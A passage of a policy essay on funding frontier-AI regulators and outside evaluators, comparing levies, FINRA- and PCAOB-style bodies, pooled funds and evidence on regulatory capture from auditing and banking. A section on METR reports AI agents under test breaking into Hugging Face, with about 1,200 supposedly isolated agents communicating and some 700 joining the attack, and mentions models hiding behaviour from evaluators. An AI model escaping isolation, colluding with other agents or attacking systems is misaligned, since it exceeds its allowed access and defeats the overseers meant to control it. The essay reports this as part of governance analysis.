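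Separating the relevant revenue is a reasonable answer to the conglomerate problem, although it will be harder for AI than for a social network. A company might sell a model by subscription, build it into office software and use it internally to write code. A rule could count all revenue from subscriptions and developer access, and a published percentage of revenue from bundled products. The percentage would be crude, but firms would know it in advance.

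The FDA's tobacco fees have a simpler base. A statute sets the total, which the agency divides among classes of product, such as cigarettes and cigars, and then among the manufacturers and importers in each class by market share. It can calculate those shares from federal excise tax records, which companies already have to keep accurately. When one company loses customers to another, part of its fee shifts to that competitor. AI developers pay no excise tax on their models, so an AI regulator would have to build its own records or rely on company accounts.

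The tobacco law also shows how a levy can become outdated. Congress set the total at $712 million for fiscal 2019 and every year after, with no adjustment for inflation, and consumer prices have since risen by more than a quarter. The 2009 law that created the fee listed six classes of tobacco product but not e-cigarettes, so makers of traditional products paid for the FDA's work on e-cigarettes, which grew into one of the agency's biggest tasks.

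An AI levy could go wrong in the same way if the legislature based the formula on today's definition of a frontier model. Developers may find ways to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would need supervision but bring in no money. New York partly guards against this by tying the total to actual costs instead of a fixed sum. But its office can only recommend that the legislature change the Act's thresholds.

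### Prices, newcomers and other firms' risks

Companies might pass a levy on to customers. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would add two cents to a $20 monthly subscription if they passed on all of it. Even after A's departure, the increase would be about three cents. The levy would matter more if the regulator's budget grew much faster than the industry, which is a good reason to publish the rate each year and let payers challenge the costs behind it.

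The effect on competition depends heavily on the formula. Equal shares would favour incumbents, because E would pay a share of its revenue 16 times as large as A's. A revenue-based levy removes most of that advantage. Larger firms keep a small advantage because each extra dollar a firm earns enlarges the total base and so lowers the rate on all its revenue. For a firm with share *s* of the base, an extra dollar of revenue adds 0.1 × (1 − *s*) cents to its bill. This is 0.06 cents for A and almost 0.1 cents for E, amounts far too small to determine which firm wins a market.

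A threshold protects newcomers more directly. New York's has a sharp edge, since a developer with $499 million of revenue owes nothing and one with $501 million owes a full share. Under the illustrative levy the jump would be only about $500,000, but with equal shares it would be tens of millions. A sliding scale removes the jump by charging only for revenue above an allowance. If the first $5 billion were free, the bills would be:

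| Developer | Revenue above $5 billion | Bill | Change from flat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $75 billion | $85.7 million | +$5.7 million |
| B | $55 billion | $62.9 million | +$2.9 million |
| C | $35 billion | $40 million | 0 |
| D | $10 billion | $11.4 million | –$3.6 million |
| E | 0 | 0 | –$5 million |

The allowance protects small developers and costs the two largest firms fairly little. But it makes the regulator slightly more dependent on those two firms, raising their combined share of its income from 70 to 74 percent.

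The fairness complaint is harder to answer, because a careful developer can end up paying to supervise a careless one. If E had a serious accident and the regulator spent an extra $10 million investigating it, A would pay $4 million of that under a revenue-based levy and E would pay only $250,000.

Supporters of levies can appeal to the polluter-pays principle, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 1972. It holds that polluters should bear the cost of preventing and controlling their pollution. AI developers as a group create the need for a frontier regulator, so on this view it is fairer for them to pay for it than for taxpayers to. Developers also benefit from the supervision of their competitors, since a disaster at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them.

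This is a strong argument for charging the industry, but a weaker one for dividing the bill by revenue. A strict polluter-pays rule would charge each developer for the risk it creates, but nobody can yet measure that risk well enough to bill for it. Combining a levy for fixed costs with a $2 million fee for each review would come closer to that rule, because each firm would pay for the reviews it causes.

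Even so, the levy should probably still cover incident investigations. New York relies on developers to report their own accidents. If E had to pay $10 million for an investigation, it would have a strong reason to decide that an accident was not reportable. Spreading the cost over all five firms is unfair to A, but it means E pays much less when it reports an accident. Fines for breaking the rules can still make careless developers pay more without charging honest ones for reporting.

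## Industry-funded standards bodies and outside evaluators paid by developers

New York's levy will fund work by a state office, while several proposals from 2026 would have developers pay private bodies to write or run tests. Such bodies could raise money without waiting for Congress and pay salaries closer to the industry's. But they would also have closer ties to the developers they assess. How much that matters depends mainly on who picks the evaluator and whether a developer can stop paying.

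### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed that the US set up a standards body to test frontier models. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models the body would test. The body could be a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

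Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis writes that funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so the body could hire leading researchers and test on a large scale. The proposal doesn't specify a budget, a formula for dividing it, or what would happen if a developer refused to pay.

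Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. FINRA charges each brokerage a percentage of its revenue and a fee for each registered broker, and it collects a small charge on sales of securities. Firms also pay for services such as staff registration and exams. These charges bring in well over $1 billion a year. FINRA sets its own budget and files any change in its fees with the SEC. A new fee can take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. Congress doesn't vote on the budget or the fees. FINRA also keeps fines out of its ordinary operating budget, so it doesn't rely on them to pay its staff.

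A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so a firm that resents an investigation can't leave without giving up its business. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas Hassabis's body would have only a handful of payers and, in its voluntary phase, couldn't stop them from leaving. If it had the same budget as the illustrative regulator and developer A left after a bad result, the body would lose $80 million, or 40 percent of its income. Congress could prevent this by making payment compulsory from the start, even while testing remained voluntary.

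The body would also decide who counts as a frontier developer, because its benchmarks would define a frontier model. If only frontier developers paid, each additional one would reduce the others' bills. A sixth developer with $50 billion of covered revenue would cut A's bill from $80 million to $64 million. Board members from the largest firms would have a financial reason to widen the definition, even if they had no wish to burden a competitor.

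Critics say that FINRA is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than pay for compliance. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, and FINRA may have had other reasons to be slow, so this doesn't prove that industry funding caused the leniency. Still, if a regulator with thousands of payers attracts complaints that it favours the biggest, a regulator with only five payers should expect worse complaints.

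FINRA's main protection against industry control is a board on which public members outnumber industry members. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest pull the board away from public priorities. An AI board would be especially prone to this because most people who can judge tests of frontier models work in the private sector.

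The White House was soon considering its own version. PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the new regulator would answer to the SEC, as FINRA does. Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government's restrictions on their latest models were excessive, and a standing regulator was likely to give them more certainty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, according to Kahn. In September the administration announced a much looser arrangement.

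### What the White House accord settles

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US would stick to self-regulation. None of the accord's four commitments creates a standards body, though according to its text "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Each company promised internal controls and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports.

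The companies agreed on 3 December to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement doesn't specify who will pay the auditor, but companies normally pay the auditors they hire. The government offered no money, and the companies did not agree to a common fund.

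*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines of 31 December for companies to hire an auditor and 31 January for them to have minimum internal standards in place. This order is odd because the auditors will start up to a month before there are standards to audit against. The companies will also write those standards themselves. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract and receive no findings for a year.

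### Three ways to pay an evaluator

Under the accord, a developer hires and pays its own evaluator, as a listed company does with its auditor. A government could instead choose the evaluator and make the developer pay. In a third arrangement, all covered developers pay into a *pooled fund*, and a third party assigns evaluators and pays them from it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the bank appoints the reviewer, and the bank pays in both cases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the same power for extra reviews of AI systems.

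Suppose that outside evaluators did all 20 of the illustrative regulator's reviews, four for each developer, at $2 million each. If every developer pays for its own reviews, each owes $8 million. If they all pay into a fund in proportion to revenue, A owes $16 million and E owes $1 million. The fund reduces A's power to punish an evaluator for an unfavourable report, though the split seems unfair to A. When developers pay for their own reviews, an evaluator hired by A and E earns $8 million from each and loses half of that income if A goes elsewhere. With a fund, A owes its $16 million no matter who does the reviews.

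If the government assigns evaluators but developers still pay them directly, evaluators get some of the protection that a shared fund would give them. A developer can't choose a gentler evaluator next time, but it can still dispute the invoice or pay late, which could badly hurt a small evaluator. Having each developer pay the government in advance would solve this without making one developer pay for another's reviews.

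### Laws and bills that leave the choice to developers

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require outside assessment of "very large" developers. These are companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. The developer would choose the IVO and, since the bill provides no other money for assessments, would also pay it.

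A separate yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. It would also cover smaller companies, starting at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The developer could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the department. An IVO would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not revise it before the department saw it. But the bill itself would not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that had criticised it.

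The threat of losing its licence would be an IVO's main reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified proved not safe enough, unless the IVO had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. That exception encourages IVOs to report problems, but the threat would be weak if only two or three IVOs existed and the department couldn't do without one. The bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to foresee, except where there was wilful misconduct. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that IVOs should not have this protection once the public depends on their work. Early protection might still persuade cautious firms to enter the market, and ARI would allow it while government examiners were checking the same risks.

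The bill does not authorise funding or set a charge for an IVO licence, whereas the Obernolte–Trahan draft does both. The bill's only fee falls on large developers and covers the cost of registering them, so the department would need appropriations to license IVOs, read their reports and issue emergency orders. Developers would have up to a year to retain an IVO after the department licensed the first one with room for a client, so that year would never begin if Congress never funded licensing staff. A company with no revenue would also escape both kinds of review, however much it spent on training.

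Illinois has gone further than Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028. The developers will presumably hire and pay the auditors, as companies do for financial audits. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, so it could end the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

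California's SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 2028, as Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* when the legislature passed the bill. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use an IVO. This gives a developer more leverage than it has under a compulsory scheme, because it can reject every strict verifier and go without verification.

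### Assigned evaluators and pooled funds

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report and say whether it disagreed. Developers would therefore hire their own evaluators, but the framework suggests ways to make evaluators less dependent on them. The government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators. Agencies could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. These measures are optional, so a legislature could adopt the framework and still have developers pay their evaluators.

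ARI would begin with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market of IVOs exists yet. In a second phase, each developer would also choose an accredited IVO for each type of risk. In a third, the developer would choose one IVO, the government would assign another, and government examiners would still do some of the work. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. A large difference between two assessments would prompt a review.

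The pairing would also help the regulator detect whether IVOs favour the developers that choose them, an advantage ARI doesn't mention. Two IVOs would examine the same developer for the same risk, but the developer would have chosen only one of them. If the chosen IVOs were regularly more favourable over several years, the regulator would have direct evidence of this bias.

ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue that can come from any one developer. The cap has to be fairly high. An IVO whose only clients are five covered developers must earn at least 20 percent of its income from one of them, and it can stay at 20 percent only if all five pay equally. A cap of 40 percent would require at least three clients. IVOs could meet a lower cap by also working for banks or hospitals that use AI, but that work might require different skills.

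Kalkar and colleagues have the most complete plan for a pooled fund. Companies would have to pay in advance, on a sliding scale that also reflected how much work their models were likely to need. A public body would approve the budget and the fees. A fund administrator, with neither companies nor IVOs in its governance, would then divide the money among five accounts:

- evaluations themselves;
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident response;
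- grants for better methods and for new evaluators;
- public reports that combine findings from many evaluations;
- the cost of running and overseeing the fund.

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan. A committee would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices, and would rotate the work among the qualified bidders or hold a competition between them. A company could object to an IVO over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the IVO delivered its evidence. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

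The reserve is perhaps the best idea in the plan. Neither the companies that paid into it nor the IVO being checked could veto a repeat test. An evaluator would know that someone else might redo its tests with money already set aside.

A fund also creates a new risk because every IVO would depend on the same customer. An IVO that displeases the fund administrator may have no other source of work, whereas one hired directly by developers can look for another contract if it loses one. A developer that gained influence over the administrator would also gain influence over every IVO. This is a good reason to keep companies out of the fund's governance and to publish the rules for assigning work. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe do not exist yet, so a fund could take years to set up.

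| Plan | Who chooses the evaluator? | How does the evaluator get paid? | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Presumably by the developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed IVOs | By the developer | Yes, if very large |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably by the developer | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Presumably by the developer | No |
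| Anthropic | Developer; random assignment is an option | By the developer; public or pooled money is an option | Yes |
| ARI, final phase | Developer chooses one, government assigns one | Developers' fees, through the regulator's fund | Yes |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Fund administrator and its committee | From a compulsory pooled fund | Yes, for systems the law selects |

### The audit overseer's compulsory fee

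Kalkar and colleagues take much of their plan from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the accountants of American listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board draws up a yearly budget, which the SEC must approve, and bills listed companies in proportion to their market value, though the smallest pay nothing. Brokerages have also paid a share since 2010. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million.

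Collecting the board's fee is simple because an accounting firm may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the fee is overdue, and a listed company can't easily do without that opinion. An AI fund could use the same method only if a developer needed the evaluator's report for something, such as permission to release a model. Under California's law, a developer that refused to pay could go without a report.

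The PCAOB shows that a compulsory fund can collect from an industry for more than 20 years without letting any firm withhold its share. It doesn't show that a fund can choose evaluators, because the money pays only for the overseer, and each company still hires and pays its own accountants directly. Under an exact copy for AI, developers would hire their own IVOs and all pay for a public body to inspect the IVOs' work. That would be easier to set up than Kalkar and colleagues' fund, and it would pay for the oversight that the FRONTIER Act leaves to appropriations.

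Thousands of companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), so losing one hardly changes what the others pay. An AI fund would depend on a few developers as heavily as the levies in the previous section do. Compulsory fees also don't protect a body from politicians. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties into the SEC, though the provision failed in the Senate.

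### Evidence from pollution audits and bond ratings

The best evidence on who should pay outside evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

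Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what number the plant needed. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

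The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund achieved on its own. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the payment, because auditors who expect their work to be checked have a reason to be honest whoever pays them. A legislature that copied only the fund might get weaker results. Kalkar and colleagues' reserve for repeat tests and ARI's paired assessments come closer to the trial's full set of reforms.

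AI models would also be harder to check than smokestack emissions. An engineer can repeat a particulate reading with a standard instrument, and a large gap between the readings means that someone was probably wrong. But two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model can help build a weapon because they used different tests or because one tried harder to draw out the model's abilities. Paying evaluators for matching a repeat test could therefore lead them all to use the same method, including its mistakes. Random assignment would also help less if few evaluators were qualified. With only three, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same evaluator as last time, and all three would know they would soon work with that developer again.

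Bond rating, a market with few agencies, offers evidence on evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate. Credit-rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after 1974. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched to *issuer-pays*, in which the rated company chooses and pays the agency, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

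The increase in ratings appeared only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, meaning those likely to bring in larger fees or those of lower credit quality. It is therefore hard to attribute to a general change in the economy or in the agency's methods. The higher ratings may still have been accurate, since Standard & Poor's could have been too strict before 1974, and the comparison with Moody's can't show whether it was. One switch by one agency is also weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

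Both studies are still evidence against letting developers choose their evaluators. An evaluator of frontier models would have a few very large clients, and its results would matter most when a model was close to a danger threshold. Under those conditions, Standard & Poor's gave more generous ratings and Gujarat's auditors reported numbers that suited their clients. Concern for their reputation might restrain AI evaluators more than it restrained pollution auditors, because the public would be watching. But it didn't stop the rating agencies from giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages before 2008.

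### METR and OpenAI's computing credits

Independence is harder to judge when a developer gives something other than money. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. Stan reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR used them on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

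This was a mild case of issuer-pays, since OpenAI gave METR credits for the inquiry and METR had no fee to lose. METR's report was still critical, finding that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Evaluators can't avoid some dependence on developers, because only a developer can provide access to its unreleased models, and reviewing the records of more than a thousand agents takes a lot of computing.

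A developer can reduce or stop its gifts of credits to an evaluator. If OpenAI had allowed $100,000 of credits, METR might have read a quarter as much material, and readers of its report could not easily have judged what it had missed. An evaluator that hopes for more credits also has some reason to be tactful. Using a model from the same family creates a technical problem too, because it might overlook the same behaviour that related models were trying to hide.

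A pooled fund could have paid for the $400,000 in credits, which cost a fifth as much as one review by the illustrative regulator. But OpenAI would then have earned revenue from an investigation of its own accident. It would be better to legally require developers to give evaluators, free of charge, the access and as much computing as they reasonably need. Banks already have to open their books to examiners without charging them. The fund could then pay for the evaluator's staff and for a second model from another company, so that the inquiry would not depend entirely on the technology under investigation.

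The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems, and to other information reasonably necessary for an assessment. But it doesn't specify who would pay for the computing.

### Industry money for tests but not for standards

A Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposes separating three jobs: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the testing infrastructure, and running evaluations. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications. Companies could pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that already builds AI benchmarks. The aim is to use industry money for the expensive part while keeping it out of decisions about what the industry must do.

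The division looks affordable, because a standard needs expert time and consultation, while testing also needs secure facilities and large computers. If the illustrative regulator spent $10 million of its $200 million on standards, taxpayers could cover that part with an amount equal to CAISI's current allocation, and developers would pay the other $190 million. The standards would then depend on a yearly vote in Congress, but that risk seems manageable for such a small sum.

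The distinction between paying for testing and paying for the standard itself holds fairly well for buildings and machines, since the same secure room can be used to test against a strict standard or a lenient one. It is much weaker for the tests themselves. Suppose a neutral panel decides that no released model may give "substantial help" to someone making a biological weapon. Whoever writes the test questions has to decide what counts as help, how many attempts the model gets and what score counts as a failure. If developers pay for those choices, they can affect the standard without changing its wording.

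Companies can also influence a standard by leaving some tests unfunded. If they fund excellent tests for cyberattacks and none for deception, the neutral panel can still write a rule about deception, but nobody will be able to enforce it. Hassabis's proposal would further weaken the separation between developing tests and setting standards, since one mostly industry-funded body would develop the tests and set the benchmark scores that define a frontier model.

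Dividing costs differently between public and industry funders would help. Public money could pay for test questions and pass marks as well as the written standard, and industry money could pay for computers, secure sites and software that any evaluator can use. An independent committee would have to decide which tools to build first. Standards bodies also rely on experts lent by companies, so a developer that sends ten engineers to a drafting group gains influence even if it contributes no money.

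A ban on all industry money may be stricter than necessary. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, once relied partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. The law that created the PCAOB replaced those contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies. Industry still pays for the standards, but a company that dislikes a new rule can't withhold its money. The fee has been a reasonable substitute for public money because thousands of companies pay it. If only five AI developers paid, each developer and the people writing the standards would know how much of the budget that developer provided.

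## How firms that pay can influence the regulator

A firm that pays its regulator may be able to take its money elsewhere, hold it back, contest the bill or bargain over it. The regulator may also treat a large payer leniently because it needs that firm to stay in business. Whether any of this can happen depends largely on how the law sets the charge. American banking is a good test because many bank supervisors rely on fees from banks that can choose a different supervisor.

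### Five channels and their conditions

A firm can threaten to leave its regulator only if another body can lawfully oversee it, or if it can drop out of the class of firms that the law covers. The regulator must also stand to lose the firm's fee. The firm doesn't have to state the threat, since the regulator can work out what a departure would cost.

A firm can put pressure on a regulator by withholding payment if it can keep operating while it owes money. It can also contest the bill, which requires only an unclear rule and a court willing to hear the case. Meta and TikTok won their case against the EU's platform fees, but the court left the fees in force for the time being. If a court suspended developer A's bill for a year, the illustrative regulator would go without $80 million, half of its fixed costs.

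Drug companies get a chance to bargain with the FDA every five years, when its power to charge them fees expires, and they have used it to negotiate goals for drug reviews. If a regulator sets its own charges, firms can try to bargain with it at any time.

If a regulator's income falls when a firm does badly, the regulator will want to keep that firm in business, even if the firm does nothing to influence it. Suppose a delayed release costs A $5 billion in revenue and no competitor picks up those sales. Under a levy fixed at 0.1 percent of revenue, the regulator would lose $5 million. If the levy instead divided a fixed budget of $200 million among the developers, the regulator would lose nothing, because the other four would cover the $3.1 million drop in A's bill.

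A compulsory formula that divides a fixed budget therefore closes some channels and leaves others open:

| Channel | What it needs | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Another lawful overseer, or a way out of the covered class | Open |
| Withholding payment | Ability to operate while in debt to the regulator | Closed, if the penalty is serious |
| Contesting the bill | An unclear rule and a court | Open, but narrower if the rule is precise |
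| Bargaining | Someone with power to change the charge | Closed to a single firm; open to the industry when the budget or formula comes up for revision |
| Regulator's wish to keep a payer | Income that falls when the payer shrinks | Mostly closed |

A still has some influence through the last channel because its failure would raise the other four firms' bills by two-thirds. The regulator could expect those firms to fight its next budget, which gives it some reason to protect A, though a much weaker one than losing 40 percent of its income would.

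### State and federal examiners at the same bank

A US bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. Federally chartered banks, called national banks, pay the OCC. State-chartered banks pay their state's supervisor. The Federal Reserve also supervises the state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, supervises the rest. Neither federal body charges these banks for examinations.

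At many state banks the two supervisors take turns, with a change every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, which a journal published the following year, used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners at the same bank. The calendar decides who comes next, so a bank can't arrange to have the gentler examiner in a bad year. An earlier draft covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

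Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe distress) based on its capital, loans, management and other features. Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks were also more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated them more harshly than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of such trouble.

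This is strong evidence that the choice of examiner affects the rating, but much weaker evidence about fees, because state supervisors differ from federal ones in several ways. State examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones when local unemployment was high, which suggests they wanted to protect local jobs and lending. The gap in strictness was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners.

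Agarwal and colleagues had no figures for the fees each bank paid, so they used bank size as a proxy because state fees rise with assets. They found that state examiners' relative leniency was about 30 percent greater for a bank one standard deviation larger. A regulator that favoured its biggest payers would produce this pattern. But large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change charters, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

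Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues changed their explanation of why some states were more lenient than others. Their 2012 abstract listed capture by the industry among the reasons. A year later, they reported no support for corruption, a category that included examiners going easy on banks in the hope of a job. Both versions report the gap between state and federal ratings.

The FDIC is also funded by banks, through deposit insurance premiums, yet federal examiners were stricter than state ones. An insured bank cannot escape those premiums by changing its charter, and the FDIC has to pay out if the bank fails. If fees did make state supervisors more lenient, the reason may have been that banks could take their fees to another regulator, rather than that banks paid for their own supervision.

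Kisin and Manela's *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), a working paper on banking, studies the link between funding and incentives. To isolate the effect of fees, researchers need banks that pay different amounts but are otherwise alike. Fee schedules can help identify them. The OCC charges a lower rate on each further portion of a bank's assets, so two banks just above and below a threshold are nearly the same size but bring in different amounts for each dollar of assets they add. If supervision changed abruptly at those thresholds, size and complexity would not explain the change well.

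### The Office of Thrift Supervision and its largest payer

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw thrifts, which are banks that specialise in home loans, and was funded by their fees. The largest thrift was Washington Mutual (WaMu), with about $300 billion in assets. It paid the OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Those figures imply total revenue of roughly $200 million to $250 million a year, about as much as the illustrative regulator needs. Developer A's 40 percent share would be around three times WaMu's.

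The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) also competed for banks. In its *Annual Report 2007* (2007), its director, John Reich, listed promoting the thrift charter as a major goal and mentioned a new information booth for industry conferences. In March 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter to become a thrift. The plan would move $88.9 billion of assets from the OCC to a system that some people considered more tolerant, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006).

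Countrywide's chairman gave a different reason in National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*, saying that a thrift charter suited a company focused on home loans. That is plausible for a mortgage lender, so the move doesn't prove that Countrywide wanted weaker supervision. But it does show how quickly a large payer could leave, since only four months passed between the announcement and the first day under the new supervisor.

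Washington Mutual (WaMu) failed in September 2008. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that, over five years, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu and its subprime lender, Long Beach. The agency's staff did not discuss enforcement action among themselves until 2008. The OTS kept its own records of whether other thrifts had fixed their problems, but for WaMu it relied on the bank's system.

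In May 2007 Reich cancelled lunch with a colleague to have lunch with WaMu's chief executive, and called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. When Reich decided in July 2008 to impose a memorandum of understanding, a mild and unpublished sanction, he told the chief executive in an apologetic email. The OTS did not put the sanction in place until three weeks before the bank failed.

The subcommittee mainly blamed a culture of deference, senior officials who did not back their examiners, and a readiness to excuse risk because of short-term profits. It was more cautious about the fees, concluding that conflicts of interest "may have" made the OTS less willing to act. But Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, called the relationship a "clear conflict of interest", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*.

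Two former chief risk officers at WaMu, who had also dealt with the OCC, testified that the OTS was softer. Bank fees also funded the OCC, so fees alone can't explain the difference. One reason may be that the OCC depended less on any one bank. When Chase Manhattan moved to a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees equal to only 2 percent of its budget.

Some thought the OCC was not much better. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction*, written when Congress was considering a separate consumer agency, accused both agencies of treating banks as customers and avoiding actions that might drive them away. GAO found that fewer than 2 percent of banks actually switched between federal and state charters from 1990 to 2004, but that one large bank's move could affect a regulator's budget. The low number is only mildly reassuring, because a firm that threatens to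 leave will stay if the regulator gives in.

Congress abolished the OTS through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over its work on thrifts the next year. This removed one option, but banks can still choose between state and federal charters. The New England Real Estate Journal was therefore wrong to report that the Act had ended lenders' ability to shop for regulators.

### Where an AI developer could go

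A developer couldn't avoid New York's levy just by moving its headquarters to another state, because it would also have to give up its customers in New York. Developers could more realistically avoid the levy together, by persuading Congress to override the state's law.

Moving to another country would help a developer escape only some laws. A rule that covers every model on sale in a country also applies to foreign developers. A licence for training runs or data centres, like the ones ControlAI proposes, would apply only to computers inside the country. A developer could therefore train its model abroad and sell it at home, unless the law also covered imported models.

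A developer's choice of outside evaluator would most closely resemble a bank's choice of charter. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could replace an IVO that had criticised it, and under California's scheme it could go without one. An IVO paid equally by five developers would lose 20 percent of its income if one left, a larger share than WaMu contributed to OTS revenue. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of an IVO that became too lenient, but it would first have to notice the leniency.

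A developer could also keep a model for internal use. It would then avoid any fee triggered by release, and a levy on revenue would not apply to the model until it improved something the company sold. A developer gives up a lot by holding back a model if customers are its only source of value, but it gives up less as models do more of its own research and programming. New York limits this option because its reporting duties and its ban on developers that don't pay also cover models used only internally.

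### Influence without fees

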